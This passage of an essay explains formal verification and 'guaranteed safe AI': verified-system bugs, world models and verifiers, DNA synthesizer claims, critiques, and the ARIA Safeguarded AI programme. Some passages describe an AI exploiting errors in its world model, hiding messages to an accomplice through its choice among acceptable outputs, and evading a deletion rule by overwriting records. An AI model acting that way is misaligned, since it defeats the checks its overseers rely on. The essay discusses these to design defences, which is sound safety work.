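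They also describe facts separately from requirements. "Visitors enter one at a time" could be a fact about the turnstile or something the software has to ensure. A proof that lists a requirement among its facts assumes part of what it was supposed to establish.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three projects that had produced programs with machine-checked proofs to keep data consistent across several servers. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching for more than eight months.

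Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users. The proofs relied on assumptions about this layer that were false. For example, one system's proof assumed that no message arrives twice, but its shim used a network protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates. In another system, a client could insert an extra command into a request because unverified code mishandled the request's text. The other five bugs were in specifications and verification tools. One tool could accept a program as verified when the prover had crashed.

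The long search found no bugs in the verified parts, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. The results also suggest that an inspector should look first at the boundary between verified and unverified code. A testing toolkit built for the study concentrates on that boundary and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Almost every proof about software assumes that memory keeps what the program stored, but rapidly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Verified systems have nonetheless done well against determined attackers. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that in HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

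### Proving all the layers together

Many of the shim bugs arose because two pieces of software relied on different descriptions of the boundary between them. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* recommends end-to-end verification, which proves all of a system's layers together and exposes such mismatches. It also removes the need to trust the specifications between the top and the bottom, which may be by far the longest. The definition of a programming language can fill a book, while the specification of an important program may take a page.

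Suppose the pump has two layers of software. The upper layer decides on a dose and sends a number to the lower layer, which turns the motor. Both layers treat the number as tenths of a millilitre, but their shared description mistakenly gives the unit as millilitres. A joint proof that the motor never turns more than 100 steps in an hour still succeeds, and the mistake is harmless because the motor turns the right number of steps. The intermediate description is only a step in the argument, so an error in it either makes the proof fail or doesn't change what the theorem guarantees. This holds only if the engineers do all the proofs in one system, where the tool can check that the proofs fit together.

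A person still has to read the top and bottom specifications and the assumptions about the world. As a follow-up to its verified lightbulb, the essay describes a garage-door opener that responds only to the holder of a secret cryptographic key. A thief who copies the key or forces the door can still get in, whatever has been proved about the software.

### Attacks that the specification doesn't mention

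A proof can also protect against attacks that nobody thought to list. In a code-injection attack, someone sends data that the system mistakenly runs as a program. Suppose a service that adds positive numbers has been proven to meet a specification that requires only that every answer be positive. An attacker who could run their own code on the service could make it return 0, which would violate the specification. The proof covers every input, including malicious ones, so no input can let an attacker do this. The same reasoning seems to apply to any specification that excludes at least one behaviour.

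The argument is correct only if the injected code could produce the excluded behaviour. Suppose a small verified filter replaces any answer from the adding program that isn't positive with 1. The specification then holds even if an attacker has taken over the whole adding program and makes it answer 7 to every question. So the proof shows that no attacker can gain enough control to break the specification, but an attacker may still gain a great deal of control. A specification that requires the correct sum would rule out this takeover.

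The attack must also pass through something the proof covers. In the system where a client could add commands to a request, the flaw was in unverified code, so the proof did not cover it.

Timing leaks are a different problem, because the attacker doesn't need to change what the program does. Suppose a program has been proved to accept a guess exactly when it equals the password. It compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can therefore find the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 26 tries per letter, or 208 in all, even though there are about 209 billion possible passwords. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the program's answers, and those are all correct.

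The specification misses this leak because its traces contain answers but no times. An engineer can add the times and require that they not depend on the password. Like other rules about leaks, this requirement compares one run with another. The proof then needs a model of the processor that specifies how long each instruction takes.

### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to everything a powerful AI system does. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements people have specified. They call this the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI.

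*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The world model corresponds closely to E in Jackson and Zave's scheme, and the safety specification to R.

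"Safety" is broader here than in Alpern and Schneider's definition. It covers whatever matters most about the system's behaviour, including limits on the probability of harm and rules that compare one run with another. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much assurance they would give, and the table shows some of these versions.

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
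|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary |
| Specification | An English sentence that an AI system interprets | A handwritten formal rule for a limited property | A formal account of everything people want, in all contexts |
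| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A buyer needs to know about all three. Even a flawless proof gives little assurance about the real world if it holds only relative to a simulator that nobody can inspect.

An imperfect world model can still be useful. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but about 37 percent for 1,000. Keeping it at 99 percent for 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

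The calculation assumes, though, that the model's errors occur by chance, and a capable AI system may look for them without anyone intending it to. Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one plan in a million. A system that compares a million plans and picks the one with the best prediction is likely to pick that one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for specifications, which may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises for them.

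### A DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters that the customer supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two very different safety goals for these machines. The first, which they consider an easy early application, is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The second is for an AI system to verify for each order that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. A manufacturer who advertises a "provably safe synthesizer" could therefore mean several things.

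| Claim | What the proof must establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The software finds each order on the list before it releases any chemicals | Every sequence on the list is safe, and nobody can bypass the software |
| The machine makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | The software compares each order with the list and refuses a match | The list is complete, and no altered version of a listed sequence is dangerous |
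| Nothing the machine makes can harm people | No sequence that the machine accepts is harmful in any use | The model is right about every way in which DNA can affect a human body |

The claim about the approved list is an ordinary safety property of software. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 sequences of 100 letters, far too many to test, but a proof only has to show that the machine can't start without a match. The biological judgments are made when compiling the list, and human experts can review each entry. The drawback is that the machine rejects every new sequence, including useful ones, until somebody approves it.

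Its assumptions can still fail. A customer could order two approved fragments on different days and join them into something dangerous. The machine would have followed its rule both times, because the rule applies to each order separately. The manufacturer could extend the traces to include all of a customer's orders, but the customer could then buy the second fragment elsewhere. Someone could also open the machine and replace the part that checks the list. Dalrymple and colleagues, drawing on Tegmark and Omohundro, suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. A machine that needs those keys to approve an order would then stop working.

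In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking that synthesizers verify that DNA is safe for humans. He said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. That is a strong objection to the claim that nothing a synthesizer makes can harm people, but it doesn't apply to a synthesizer that only checks orders against a list.

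*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a supporter of the approach, suggests something in between. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus isn't infectious. This takes much less work than simulating a whole body, and it errs on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only one kind of harm, so it would miss toxins, for example. It also needs a model of protein interactions that never overlooks a dangerous pair, and the essay acknowledges that the full proposal is beyond current capabilities.

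### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critique by Andrew Dickson, who objects that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. He points to the Perseverance Mars lander, where verification covered the logic of the onboard software but not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. The essay accepts this but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, an engineer who doubts that every step of the pump delivers exactly 0.1 millilitres can assume only that each delivers at most 0.12. The software must then stop at 83 steps an hour, and the proof covers every pump whose steps deliver no more than 0.12 millilitres.

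This caution has a drawback for the patient, since a typical pump will now deliver at most 8.3 milligrams an hour. Somebody also has to measure the figure of 0.12, because no proof can supply it. The same reply applies to Dickson's objection that a model needs complete data about its starting conditions. The model may need only a range for each quantity, as long as the range contains the true value.

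Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather examine the possible threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Whether this helps depends on how easy those assumptions are to check. "The bag contains at most 1 milligram per millilitre" is much easier to check than "the pump is safe", but "the model correctly predicts how readers will react to any text" is no easier to check than the safety claim it is meant to support.

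Dickson also accuses supporters of promising zero failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. The essay answers that there are many kinds of guarantee between certainty and a rough estimate. For example, a proof may establish that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of overheating. A weaker guarantee is that an estimate will become correct if the computation runs long enough, without establishing how wrong it is now. Tegmark and Omohundro's language is more open to Dickson's criticism than Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which explicitly allows probabilities.

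Dickson also worries that any guarantee about the physical world will last only a short time. A backup controller can make short guarantees useful. Suppose an AI system that nobody can verify drives a car, and a simple verified controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Before each step, the software checks whether the car will still have enough clear road to stop afterwards. If not, the backup brakes at once. Each check covers only the next step, but together the checks preserve the invariant "the backup can still stop the car in time". On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres, so the check must use the stopping distance for the worst road the car may meet.

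Hatfield-Dodds argues that large AI models have far too many parameters for anyone to verify, and that a proof which treats their rounded arithmetic as exact is worthless. The experiments with specially built networks support his point about arithmetic, at least where an attacker may have designed the network. But a verifier can check a model's outputs without analysing the model. Dalrymple and colleagues count a system as guaranteed safe if every output passes such a check, even when nobody understands how the model produced it.

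An output can satisfy the specification and still carry a hidden message. If 1,000 factory schedules are equally acceptable, an AI system's choice among them can convey about 10 bits to an accomplice, and a thousand such choices can convey a short document. The essay proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so an engineer may have to limit the number of choices instead.

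Hatfield-Dodds raises two objections to the hope that we can avoid dangerous AI agents by using AI only as a tool that writes verified software. The first is that explicit software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. The second is that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. These objections seem right, and they are a good reason to put checks on the actions themselves, like the database's check on deletions.

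A buyer also has to know that the proof describes the actual machine being bought. Dickson points out that the machine could contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. The essay suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. A signature can show that the right software is installed, but the buyer still has to trust the hardware that reports it, so a signature can't replace physical inspection.

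The two sides differ less about chatbots. Dickson doesn't expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, and the essay agrees that natural language is too open for this method. The essay recommends guaranteed safe AI for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson also doubted that AI would help with models and specifications before it became dangerous. AI systems have since become very good at proofs but have a more mixed record at writing specifications.

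### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme, grew out of these ideas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing it with £59 million, according to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs before they take effect. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

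In November 2025 the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer pay for specialised AI systems. General models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for those systems to tools for modelling and proof.

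In her revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is developing open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, and that help people review the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

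One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once had their own wires but now run over the internet. ARIA also invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. These teams must state which attackers and assumptions they have considered, and a separate team then attacks the software. Combining proof with attack makes sense given what Fonseca and colleagues found.

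Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start than medicine or transport, because much of the environment is software that engineers can describe exactly. The plan is to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the programme's tools improve, and those will test the harder part of the original idea. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

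### Questions to ask

Suppose a company claims that its AI agent provably never deletes a customer's record without approval. A buyer could ask:

- **Which property?** Ask for the exact statement that was proved, and try to think of a bad system that satisfies it. If any earlier approval counts, one approval on Monday could permit a thousand deletions on Friday.
- **Over which traces?** Find out which events the traces contain and how long they can be. If "delete" is the only event that counts, the agent could overwrite a record with blanks.
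- **For which inputs?** A proof may cover any text the model could produce, or only inputs below a certain size. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried.
- **Under which assumptions?** For each one, ask who checked it, who would notice if it stopped being true, and what the system would do then. A likely one here is that the agent has no other route to the database.
- **Checked by what?** A small proof checker that the buyer can run deserves more trust than the company's own test report. The buyer should also confirm that the proof is about the version now in use.
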